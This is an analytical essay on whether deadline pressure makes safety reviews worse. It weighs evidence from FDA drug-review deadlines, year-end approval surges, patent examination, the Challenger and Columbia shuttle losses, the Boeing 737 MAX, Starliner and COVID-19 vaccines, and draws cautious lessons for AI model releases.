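The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. In the two decades before 1992, the agency had no deadline for its reviews, and critics complained that it was slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, and in return set deadlines that ran from the date a company submitted its application. The FDA had 12 months to review a standard drug, reduced to 10 after 1997, and six months to review a priority drug, meaning one that improves significantly on existing treatments or treats a condition that has no satisfactory one. If it missed the deadline for more than one drug in ten, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

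Once a drug was late, it could no longer count towards the target, so the agency had much less reason to hurry. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), saw that this allows a statistical test. If the deadline affects when the agency approves drugs, approvals should cluster just before it and become less frequent afterwards. The drugs approved just before the deadline should also have more safety problems than the rest if hurrying harms the review.

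Drug approvals clustered around the FDA's review deadlines. Carpenter's team studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated, for each month of a review, the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved. After 1992, that chance jumped in the sixth month for priority drugs, which it had not done before. For standard drugs, it jumped in the twelfth month until the deadline moved to the tenth month in 1997, and in the tenth month after that. The work of reviewing a drug did not shrink by two months in 1997, so this is strong evidence that the deadlines affected when the FDA decided.

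### Were the hurried approvals worse?

Carpenter first published on this in 2008, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. They reported serious safety problems in 14% of the drugs that the FDA approved just before the deadline, compared with 3% of other drugs. FDA officials disputed the finding in a letter to the journal that published it. With corrected data, the figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before the deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

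The gap remained large after the correction, but those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A simple calculation puts the true difference between 2 and 18 percentage points, and reclassifying a handful of drugs would change the estimate considerably.

The 2012 study compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with all others among 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. The odds of a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, were 3.27 times as high for the near-deadline drugs (95% interval about 1.2 to 8.7). If 5% of the other drugs got a new boxed warning, for example, about 15% of near-deadline drugs would. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high, but withdrawals are rare and the interval is wide, from 1.5 to 32. Near-deadline drugs also had about 70% more safety alerts.

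Drugs approved near a deadline could have more problems simply because reviewers finish the easy drugs early. Suppose half of all drugs are simple and 4% of them later cause problems, while the other half are complicated and 12% cause problems. If reviewers approve the simple drugs in a few months and need all the available time for the complicated ones, drugs approved near the deadline will cause problems three times as often, even if the deadline did no harm.

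Carpenter's team tried to rule this out by comparing drugs for the same disease and accounting for priority status, the year of submission, the company's experience and how many drugs for the disease the FDA had already approved. They also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at a similar point in the review before 1992, when there was no deadline. If drugs that take ten months were just harder to review, the older ones should have caused as many problems, but they didn't. This is the most persuasive check, but it is weakened by the fact that doctors and regulators got better at detecting side effects over those decades.

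The FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the 2012 study in a comment, *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the study left out obvious differences between the drugs and that its data contain "several clear errors". When they corrected the data and added the missing factors, they found the link between time constraints and later safety problems "neither robust nor statistically significant".

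The same three economists and two FDA colleagues re-examined the question using the agency's internal records. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) covers 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 onwards and on sale before 2010. By July 2016, 11 had been withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 had received a new boxed warning. Approval close to the deadline was not associated with either outcome.

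FDA staff know the agency's files better than outsiders do, but they also have an interest in showing that its deadlines are harmless. The small number of events is a bigger problem. Suppose a quarter of the 219 drugs won approval just before the deadline, and withdrawals were three times as common among them. With only 11 withdrawals, a standard test would miss that difference about half the time, and it would miss a doubling in boxed warnings about as often. The FDA result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

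A third group, Downing and colleagues, found a moderate effect among 222 drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Healio (2017) reported that 23.6% were approved near the deadline, and that safety problems emerged with 32% of all 222 products over about 12 years. Near-deadline products had 1.9 times as many of these problems as the others (interval 1.2 to 3.1). Only three of the problems were withdrawals, so nearly all were boxed warnings and official safety notices.

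Downing's group also found that products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as other products, so speed alone was evidently not the problem. The finding fits the idea that approvals go wrong when a deadline cuts a review short. It fits the objection equally well, because simple drugs would both pass review quickly and cause few safety problems later. Fricker, writing for a cancer news site, notes that the group called for more research.

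| Study | Drugs | Outcome | Near-deadline approvals compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, corrected | 314 | Serious safety problem | 15% against 5% |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | New boxed warning | Odds 3.3 times as high (1.2 to 8.7) |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | Safety withdrawal | Odds 6.9 times as high (1.5 to 32) |
| Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli | 2012 data, corrected | Safety problems after approval | No significant difference |
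| Schick, Miller and colleagues | 219 | Boxed warning or withdrawal | No association |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 | Any safety event | 1.9 times as many (1.2 to 3.1) |

These six tests are not independent, because the FDA approves only a few dozen new drugs a year and the samples overlap heavily. The researchers have mostly disagreed about how to classify the same drugs and adjust the analysis. The very large odds ratio for withdrawals deserves little weight. A two- to threefold rise in new warnings is plausible, and the corrected figures, the 2012 study and the findings of Downing's group all point that way. It is still unclear how much of the rise comes from haste and how much from harder cases.

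### Before and after 1992

Another way to look for damage is to compare all the drugs approved before the 1992 law with all those approved after it. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) did this and found 26.7 new boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs after the law, compared with 21.2 before. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in boxed warnings. Nardinelli, who worked on the FDA reanalysis, was also a coauthor of this second study.

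Even a real deadline effect would be hard to see in a before-and-after comparison. If about a quarter of drugs win approval near the deadline, and those drugs have twice the usual rate of problems, the overall rate rises by only a quarter. The 2014 figures show an increase of that size, but better detection of side effects could produce the same increase. The law also brought in money for reviewers. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the deadlines and the extra staff, which may have had opposite effects.

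Priority drugs further complicate comparisons of fast and slow reviews. Schick, Miller and colleagues found that drugs with a priority review were 3.51 times as likely to receive a boxed warning later. These drugs have the shortest deadlines, but they also treat more serious conditions, so the deadline may not be the cause. According to RAPS, an association for people who work in regulation, the FDA officials point out that more risk is medically acceptable in such drugs. For example, a cancer patient may sensibly accept a side effect that would be intolerable in a hay fever pill.

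### What a deadline squeezes out

If haste does cause some of the trouble, it could do so through rushed labels, even when the drugs themselves deserve approval. When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves a label that tells doctors what dose to give, which patients should avoid the drug and what to watch for. Staff usually settle the label at the end of the review. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, reviewers worried that deadlines encouraged them to rush the label.

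They also worried about having too little time to consult the agency's advisory committees, panels of outside experts who meet in public. Carpenter's team looked at drugs approved between 1986 and 2006 and found that those under a deadline were significantly less likely to go before a committee. Drugs approved right at the deadline seemed less likely still, but this result was significant in only one of two analyses. The researchers also sampled 26 committee meetings on new drugs from 2008. The committees discussed the label at all of them, and the discussion was cursory at only two.

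A rushed drug label is a less serious mistake than approving a drug that should never have been sold, but it is more likely to go unnoticed because labeling involves no yes-or-no decision that someone has to defend. In an AI release, the closest equivalent to labeling is deciding who gets access to a model and which filters it has. A company could be right to release a model but set the wrong limits in its hurry, as Microsoft did when it launched Bing chat without a cap on conversation length.

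The FDA economists' 2017 conclusion counts against all this. They suggest that reviewers cannot see these later safety problems in the data available before approval. If so, more time with the same data would not help. But they tested only whether easily measured facts, such as the size of the clinical trials, predict these problems. A reviewer with another month might notice something in a patient's record that no such measure captures. To find out, researchers would have to search the files of drugs that later caused harm for signs that reviewers could have caught.

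### Deadlines nobody set

Regulators also seem to hurry when no rule requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines more than 8,000 drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. If approvals were spread evenly over the year, about 8% would fall in December. The actual share was 15% in the United States and 21% in the other places combined.

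Approvals also rose at the end of each month. The last part of the month had 45% more approvals than the others in the United States and about 50% more elsewhere. A small part of this is an accident of the calendar, since the researchers split each month at the 10th and the 20th, and the final stretch often has 11 days. There were more approvals in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in other countries, and more in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the West. (The researchers count Japan among the countries that celebrate Lunar New Year. It moved its New Year to 1 January in the nineteenth century, so including it should have blurred the pattern if anything.)

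Official targets can't easily explain these surges. The time allowed for a standard review ranges from 210 days in the European Union to 360 in Japan, yet December is busy everywhere. The FDA reports its output for a financial year that ends in September, so an agency trying to improve its official numbers would hurry in September. Cohen and colleagues think that reviewers want to finish pending work before a natural break.

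They then compared the side effects that doctors, patients and companies had reported for different drugs. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. This estimate is more certain for Europe (a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 32%) than for the United States (zero to about 51%). Month-end approvals showed a clear increase of about 24% in the United States and a doubtful one of 8% in Europe. The intervals may be too narrow because the researchers counted a drug once for each disease it treats, and their margins of error account for similarities between drugs for the same disease but not for one drug appearing several times.

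Side-effect reports are a crude measure, because a widely used safe drug can collect more of them than a rarely used dangerous one. Cohen and colleagues therefore repeated the US analysis with controls for priority status and how widely each drug was used, and the increase remained. They also checked whether agencies leave difficult drugs until the end of the year. Drugs approved in December were no more likely to have an unusual chemical structure or to be the first to act on a particular target in the body.

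Companies might also time their weakest applications to reach reviewers before Christmas. To test this, the researchers worked out which US drugs would have been due in December if the FDA had followed its review schedule exactly. Those drugs had no more side-effect reports than others. The extra reports came with the drugs that the FDA actually approved in December. This is a better check than Carpenter's team had for the formal deadline, because a difficult drug is no more likely than an easy one to have been submitted in February.

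Two other results fit the desk-clearing explanation. Drugs approved in December had more side-effect reports in years when the December rush was bigger. Drugs approved in the US just before Thanksgiving also had more side-effect reports, but drugs approved in Europe that week did not.

The researchers had no data on when agencies rejected drugs. Rejections may also surge in December, which would mean the rush affects all decisions rather than tilting them towards approval. Cohen and colleagues suspect a tilt because agencies get credit for the drugs they approve, while nobody sees the harm they prevent by rejecting one. That explanation is reasonable, but the data can't confirm it.

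Their estimate of deaths starts from the roughly 77 drugs that the United States and the European Union together approve each December. A drug approved at another time of year receives about 1,200 reports. A 20% increase for the December drugs adds roughly 18,500 reports a year, of which 7.6%, or about 1,400, concern deaths. Under other assumptions, the figure is as high as 9,000.

Neither number should be quoted without its assumptions. The US data are consistent with an increase in reports of anywhere from zero to 51%, and the same arithmetic then gives between zero and about 3,600 deaths. Each report records only a suspicion that the drug caused the side effect, and many side effects go unreported. The calculation, which Cohen and colleagues call "back-of-the-envelope", also assumes that a careful reviewer would have approved all the same drugs, but with better labels and doses.

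They also acknowledge that if agencies are normally too cautious, a laxer review in December may do patients more good than harm overall, because it gets useful medicines to people who need them. But in that case the agencies should relax their standards all year, not just for the drugs that happen to be under review before a holiday. One remedy they suggest is to review drugs approved during a rush a second time, for instance in early January, before they go on sale.

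AI companies also work around financial quarters, annual conferences and holidays, and their staff presumably like to finish things before a break too. Releases may therefore still cluster around these dates at a company that abolishes formal launch dates. This would be easy to check from release dates, but there are too few frontier models to learn much about harm this way.

### When the FDA gave itself more time

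In 2012 Congress renewed the fee programme, and the FDA stopped counting the first 60 days, during which it checks that an application is complete, toward its review deadlines for new drugs and biologics. This gave reviewers 12 months from submission instead of ten for a standard drug, and eight instead of six for a priority one. The agency also agreed to talk to the company halfway through the review and meet it again near the end, so that the company would hear about serious objections while it could still answer them.

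The programme required an independent contractor, Eastern Research Group, to assess the new arrangements. It reported better communication between the FDA and companies, and more approvals in the first round of review than before. A company whose drug fails the first round can resubmit it with answers to the FDA's questions, often many months later. Two extra months in the first round may therefore have brought some drugs to patients sooner by avoiding a second. A deadline that is too short can cause delay as well as mistakes if people who run out of time put off approval.

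The assessments measured how well the review process worked. They came too early to measure whether the drugs were safer, because in Downing's study the first safety event typically came 4.2 years after approval. The extra time and the extra meetings began together, so either could have caused the rise in first-round approvals.

The change allows a better test of the original claim. A standard drug approved in its tenth month was close to the deadline in 2011, but a similar drug in 2014 had two months left. If haste causes the safety problems, drugs approved in the tenth month should have become safer after the change, and the problems should have shifted to those approved in the twelfth. If difficult drugs simply take ten months to review, tenth-month drugs should have as many safety problems as before. Enough years have passed for most of the safety problems to have emerged, though a few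 dozen drugs a year is a small sample.

### Patent examiners

Patent offices make many more decisions than drug regulators, which avoids the problem of small samples. An examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office searches for earlier inventions and decides whether an application describes something new and not obvious. The office expects each examiner to complete a set amount of work, which increases with each promotion. If it gives a mid-level examiner 20 hours for an application, it would give a junior examiner about 29 hours and a senior examiner about 15 for the same one.

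Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through promotions that cut their time to review each application. They compared examiners with their own earlier records, which rules out the explanation that lenient examiners are promoted faster. After promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly, made fewer labor-intensive rejections, and granted more patents. The grant rate rose by more than ten percentage points from the junior grades to the most senior. The additional patents were of below-average quality, which suggests that many should not have been granted.

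Promoted examiners get less time per application, but they also have more experience, and the most senior can approve a patent without a supervisor's signature. They might grant more patents because they have learned to recognise a good application, or because a supervisor no longer objects. Frakes and Wasserman accounted for years of experience, and greater skill alone would not easily explain the drop in searching and in quality. The effect of having less time is harder to separate from the effect of weaker supervision, since both come with seniority.

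The direction of the effect makes sense given the law. An applicant is entitled to a patent unless the examiner can show a reason to refuse it, and finding that reason takes time. An examiner who runs out of time before finding one has to grant the patent. If applicants had to prove that their inventions were new, examiners who ran out of time would refuse more often.

The same holds for AI companies. If a company releases a model unless its testers find something alarming, shortening the tests will lead to more wrongful releases. If it releases a model only once the testers have shown that it meets a standard, shortening the tests will lead to delays instead.

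Mark Lemley, a law professor, argued in 2001 that hasty patent examination is sensible, an idea he called "rational ignorance". He reasoned that most patents turn out to be worthless and courts can look closely at the few that people fight over, so examining every application carefully would waste money. Frakes and Wasserman later repeated his calculation with their own estimates of the effects of extra examination time, and concluded that giving examiners more hours would save more in legal costs than it would spend. Both sides accept that the answer depends on the cost of correcting mistakes later, as when a court cancels a bad patent. Courts have no similar way to recall a dangerous AI model once a company has published its weights.

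### How far the comparison with AI goes

A missed deadline threatens part of the FDA's budget and brings complaints, but the agency doesn't sell the drugs it reviews and loses no customers to a rival agency. An AI company deciding on its own release is more like a drug company approving its own drug. It has more to lose by waiting than a regulator does, so one would expect it to hurry more. But it may also fear a disaster more, because a regulator doesn't pay damages or have a share price that could fall. The drug studies can't show which effect is stronger.

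A tight deadline also leaves AI testers with fewer results, as it did Apollo with Claude Opus 4.6, whereas it leaves drug reviewers with less time to read results that already exist. By the time a drug reaches the FDA, it has usually been through five to ten years of trials in people, and the review period doesn't start until the company has finished them, except in emergencies such as the authorisation of COVID-19 vaccines. If haste does some harm even in drug review, that is a reason to worry more about AI, but it doesn't let us predict how much more harm haste would do there.

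Drug reviewers also approve many broadly similar products, and doctors around the world report what goes wrong. These reports are patchy, but no reporting system for AI models is as good. The dispute between Carpenter and the FDA's economists could not have taken place without the agency's records.

None of the drug studies can measure the harm that hurrying prevents. Suppose a new medicine will prevent 600 deaths a year, and a rushed label causes 30 deaths before somebody corrects it. If rushing brings the medicine out a month earlier, it saves 50 people and does more good than harm. But the safety database will contain up to 30 reports of deaths and no record of the 50 people saved. Carpenter's team acknowledge that the deadlines may have been beneficial on balance, and Cohen's group say much the same about the December rush. Any record of AI incidents would have the same bias.

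## Investigations of hurried decisions in spaceflight, aviation and vaccines

The drug and patent records show that decisions change near a deadline, but they don't include what people said to one another as it approached. Accident investigators can sometimes find this out because they can question witnesses under oath and read internal memos. Their most detailed account of a hurried decision concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the day before the launch almost hour by hour.

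### The evening before Challenger's launch

Challenger broke up because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and cold rubber springs into place more slowly. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the contractor, Morton Thiokol, which built the rocket motors in Utah. Marshall's managers reported on launches to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston, and he reported to Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters.

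Shortly after noon on 27 January, NASA called off that day's launch because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Managers asked everyone involved whether there was any reason not to launch, and nobody mentioned the boosters. About two hours later, engineers at Thiokol learned how cold the night would be. On the first conference call, at 5:45 pm, Thiokol suggested waiting until at least noon the next day. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, took this as a recommendation to delay and thought somebody should warn Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, who was on the same call, thought Thiokol was only raising questions.

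A second call began at 8:45 pm. Thiokol's engineers had faxed their charts, some handwritten. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The air temperature forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. He argued that such a rule might prevent NASA from launching until April.

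Waiting a day for warmer weather would have done NASA little harm, but Marshall had much more to lose by agreeing with the engineers that the shuttle could not fly below 53°F. That limit would have disrupted winter launches for as long as the shuttle used those joints.

Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and was gone for about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, again argued against launching, using a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then made the decision. At about 11 pm, Thiokol told NASA that its data were inconclusive and that it recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

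Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. He said Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues had tried to prove that the motor would fail and couldn't. He said he hadn't noticed the reversal until days afterwards. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that no correct analysis could have proved that all the seals would fail, since five of the joints on Challenger held.

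The disagreement never reached the people in charge of the launch. Aldrich and Moore testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center. At about 11:30 pm, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas, which might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the O-ring question belonged at his level, had been resolved there, and involved no breach of a launch rule. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the evening's call with Thiokol.

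The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that officials would have launched Challenger if they had known all the facts. Some of its evidence is what officials said after the seven crew members had died, when nobody was likely to say they would have launched anyway. But NASA had called off a launch because of crosswinds the day before, so its managers could accept a delay, at least for a danger they already recognised as a reason to stop.

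### The flights missing from the comparison

During the evening call, somebody pointed out that hot gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), so cold couldn't be the whole explanation. The managers compared the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F without an obvious pattern. They left out the flights that had no damage. The Rogers Commission later put them back in:

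| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature had no effect on damage, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance (35 in 10,626) that the four coldest of the 24 flights were all among the seven with damage.

This calculation takes a few minutes, and the engineers had an afternoon to prepare. The shortage of time that evening can't explain why neither NASA nor Thiokol had done a careful analysis in the year since the coldest of these flights. Boisjoly said that he and Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how the rubber behaved.

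Edward Tufte, a statistician, argued in his book *Visual Explanations* that the engineers had the information they needed but displayed it badly. *Representation and Misrepresentation*, a reply Boisjoly co-wrote, accuses him of finding fault without being sure of his facts. Even a perfect chart would have ended at 53°F, far above the forecast temperature. Boisjoly admitted on the call that he couldn't quantify the danger, only that conditions were moving "away from goodness". He saw the lack of data at low temperatures as a reason to wait, but Marshall's managers treated it as a weakness in his case.

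### Schedule pressure or years of accepted damage

NASA had promised Congress and its customers routine, cheap access to space, which required frequent flights. It flew nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and wanted 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission found that even nine had strained the system. Some contract employees at Kennedy worked 72 hours a week or more. Challenger needed roughly 300 parts, and technicians took 45 of them from other shuttles.

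The pace also reduced what NASA could learn from one flight before the next. NASA held the main readiness review for Challenger on 15 January, while the previous mission was still in orbit. Inspectors found new O-ring damage on that mission's boosters on 19 January, too late for the review to consider it.

The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason said Marshall's remarks had little effect on him, but Lund said they had made him wonder what he had missed.

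In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the Challenger accident resulted from mistake, not misconduct. She disputes that managers knowingly took a risk to keep to the schedule. Over several years, NASA and Thiokol had come to regard damage to the O-rings as normal, a process she calls the "normalization of deviance". AHRQ PSNet's 2005 summary of the book, written for people who work on patient safety, says she also blamed knowledge staying within separate parts of the organisation.

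The commission's own evidence supports much of this. The designers had expected no erosion of the O-rings. When it appeared on the second shuttle flight, nobody raised it at the next readiness review. After worse damage in 1984, Marshall reported that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches and that a seal had held in tests with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 one O-ring lost 0.171 inches and failed to seal, far beyond the maximum the latest analysis predicted. Marshall then formally restricted launches, but waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

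Warnings also weakened as they moved up the hierarchy. In February 1985 Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis which noted that low temperature made leaks more likely. The version that reached the top-level review was a single page that called the risk acceptable and didn't mention temperature. In December a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, wrote to the company's project director, Allan McDonald, recommending that the file on the O-ring problem be closed, although nobody had fixed the problem. Four days later McDonald asked NASA to close it. Russell told the commission he had recommended this "because I was asked to do it."

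According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to accept the O-ring damage because the shuttle kept returning safely. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster rule out only failure rates above about 12%, so they were very weak evidence about a risk of, say, one in 50.

In its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year had directly contributed to unsafe launches, and admitted that Congress had helped to create the pressure. But it thought the Rogers Commission had overemphasised poor communication. The committee found that all levels of shuttle management had received information about the joints, and that the underlying problem was years of poor technical decisions. NASA chose to keep flying during a 27-month programme of repairs, and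 nobody suggested grounding the shuttles.

Years of accepting damage to the joints probably influenced Marshall's decision that evening more than the launch date did. Even without time pressure, Marshall would probably have rejected the 53°F limit if it had still believed that the joints had ample margin. But the flight schedule helps to explain why NASA kept accepting the damage, since grounding the shuttles would have ended its hopes of 24 flights a year. Longer reviews before each launch would have made little difference unless someone had used them to question what earlier reviews had accepted.

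### Columbia and the February 2004 date

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven on 1 February 2003. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The damage let hot gas into the wing as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere.

Foam had come loose before, on mission STS-112 in October 2002, and hit one of the boosters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had kept flying after this partly because they wanted to finish Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on time. According to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*, NASA had agreed with Congress in 2001 to launch Node 2 on 19 February 2004, to calm worries about a project that was late and over budget. The board called this date an "artificial requirement". NASA gave employees a screensaver that counted down to it.

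Physical constraints set some deadlines in spaceflight. NASA planned to send two spacecraft towards Jupiter in May 1986, and if it missed that window, the planets would not line up again for a year. No comparable window would have closed after 19 February 2004, NASA's target date for launching a section of the International Space Station.

The day after Columbia's launch, engineers saw on film that foam had struck the shuttle, but they couldn't tell how much damage it had done. Bob Page, who led the team studying the film, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, to get pictures of the wing from the military. Spaceflight Now, which published the accident investigation board's account, reports that this was the first of three requests and that NASA had at least eight other opportunities to discover the damage. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, stopped the effort after she found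 no one who would call the pictures a formal requirement.

The engineers wanted pictures because they didn't know whether the wing was damaged, but to get the pictures they had to show that it probably was. The board saw this as the same reversal of the burden of proof that Lund had described in 1986. Without pictures, managers relied on their belief that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle.

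Some managers also assumed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing in orbit. If that were true, the pictures could not have helped them decide what to do, however bad the damage was. The board asked NASA to check this assumption, and NASA found that it might have been able to prepare another shuttle, Atlantis, in time for a rescue if it had learned of the damage early. That launch would also have been hurried, and dangerous, but it would have given the crew a chance to survive.

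Deadline pressure is easier to see in the decision to keep flying after October 2002 than in the refusal to take pictures. Taking them would have delayed the mission very little. But serious foam damage would have grounded the fleet and made NASA miss the February 2004 date, so managers had reason to hope that foam was harmless. After Challenger, people had treated schedule pressure and the acceptance of substandard parts as competing explanations. *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* links the two, describing how schedule pressure had made managers increasingly willing to accept parts that performed below specification because earlier flights had returned safely with them.

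### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing took more than five years to develop and certify the 737 MAX, so the aircraft's problems cannot be blamed on a single rushed evening. Its European rival, Airbus, had announced the A320neo, an airliner with more efficient engines, in December 2010. In July 2011, American Airlines ordered 260 Airbus planes. Within weeks, Boeing dropped the idea of a completely new aircraft and launched an updated 737.

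A central aim for Boeing was to let 737 pilots switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines money. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required this training. Any new feature that pilots had to practise using could therefore become very expensive for Boeing.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose back down and could act on the reading of a single sensor. At first MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, instead of 0.6.

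The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, knew about this change. Key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements told him they did not. The training officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. A jury acquitted one of the two, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other, so how far individuals were to blame remains disputed.

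In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, MAX aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the planes keep flying, with a warning to pilots, while Boeing rewrote the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

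Even after another month of flight tests, the training officials would not have known about the change to MCAS if Boeing had still kept it from them. Competition affected this decision more by giving people a reason to withhold what they had learned than by shortening the tests. An AI developer could be similarly tempted to withhold a test result that would move a model into a category requiring costly safeguards.

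### Starliner's return without its crew

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station for a mission of eight to 14 days. As the capsule approached the station, helium leaked and five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters failed. Engineers spent weeks testing a similar thruster on the ground and found that heat could deform a seal and restrict the flow of fuel. They still couldn't reliably predict how the thrusters would behave on the way home.

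Boeing argued that Starliner was safe enough to bring the crew home, but on 24 August NASA decided to return it empty because too much uncertainty about the thrusters remained. This time, NASA did not require proof that the capsule would fail. Its leaders had Challenger and Columbia in mind, and its administrator, Bill Nelson, mentioned both when announcing the decision.

NASA also had a good alternative. The astronauts could stay on the station and return in a capsule built by SpaceX, although this kept them in space for about nine months and took seats from two other astronauts. The managers of Columbia had no alternative as easy as this. Caution is easier for a decision-maker who has prepared a substitute, as OpenAI had with its earlier version of GPT-4o, but NASA's substitute did not share the fault that worried the agency.

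Starliner landed safely in September, after 93 days in space. The crew would probably have survived if they had been aboard, but that doesn't make NASA's decision to return the capsule without them a mistake. In August nobody could rule out another failure, and one safe landing is little evidence of whether the risk was one in ten or one in 1,000.

Later findings were much more critical of the mission as a whole. In February 2026, NASA published an investigation that the team had completed the previous November, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) lists hardware failures, gaps in the testing that qualified parts for flight, and cultural problems among the causes. Thrusters had also failed on an uncrewed test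 flight in 2022, so this was another known fault that people had come to accept.

NASA classified the Starliner mission as a "Type A" mishap, the same category as the loss of Challenger and Columbia, although nobody was hurt (Bloomberg Government, *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters*, 2026). Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's administrator, wrote to staff that the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership", not hardware (*NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap*). The cautious decision in August therefore protected NASA from the consequences of earlier, worse decisions.

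### COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines show that developers can finish much sooner than usual without collecting much less evidence. Vaccine developers usually run a small trial, then a larger one, then a very large one, and build up manufacturing only when they expect to succeed. They spend much of the time waiting for one stage to finish before paying for the next. In 2020 companies overlapped the stages and made doses while the trials were still running. The US government paid several of them to do so, and ordered 100 million doses in advance from Pfizer, which financed its own development. If a vaccine had failed, its doses would have been thrown away, so the extra risk was mostly to money rather than to patients.

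The main trials were large. Pfizer and BioNTech randomly assigned 43,548 people to the vaccine or a placebo. By the time of the main analysis, 162 people in the placebo group had fallen ill with COVID-19, compared with eight in the vaccine group. Moderna's trial had 30,420 participants, with 185 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group. The trials produced results quickly partly because the virus was spreading so fast.

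The FDA required companies to follow at least half the trial participants for two months after their last dose before it would consider authorising a Covid-19 vaccine. This ruled out a vaccine before the US presidential election on 3 November 2020, and The New York Times reported that the White House held up the guidance for this reason. The agency published the requirement anyway on 6 October, and authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. It reviewed Pfizer's application in three weeks, but had begun to examine some of the data before the company applied.

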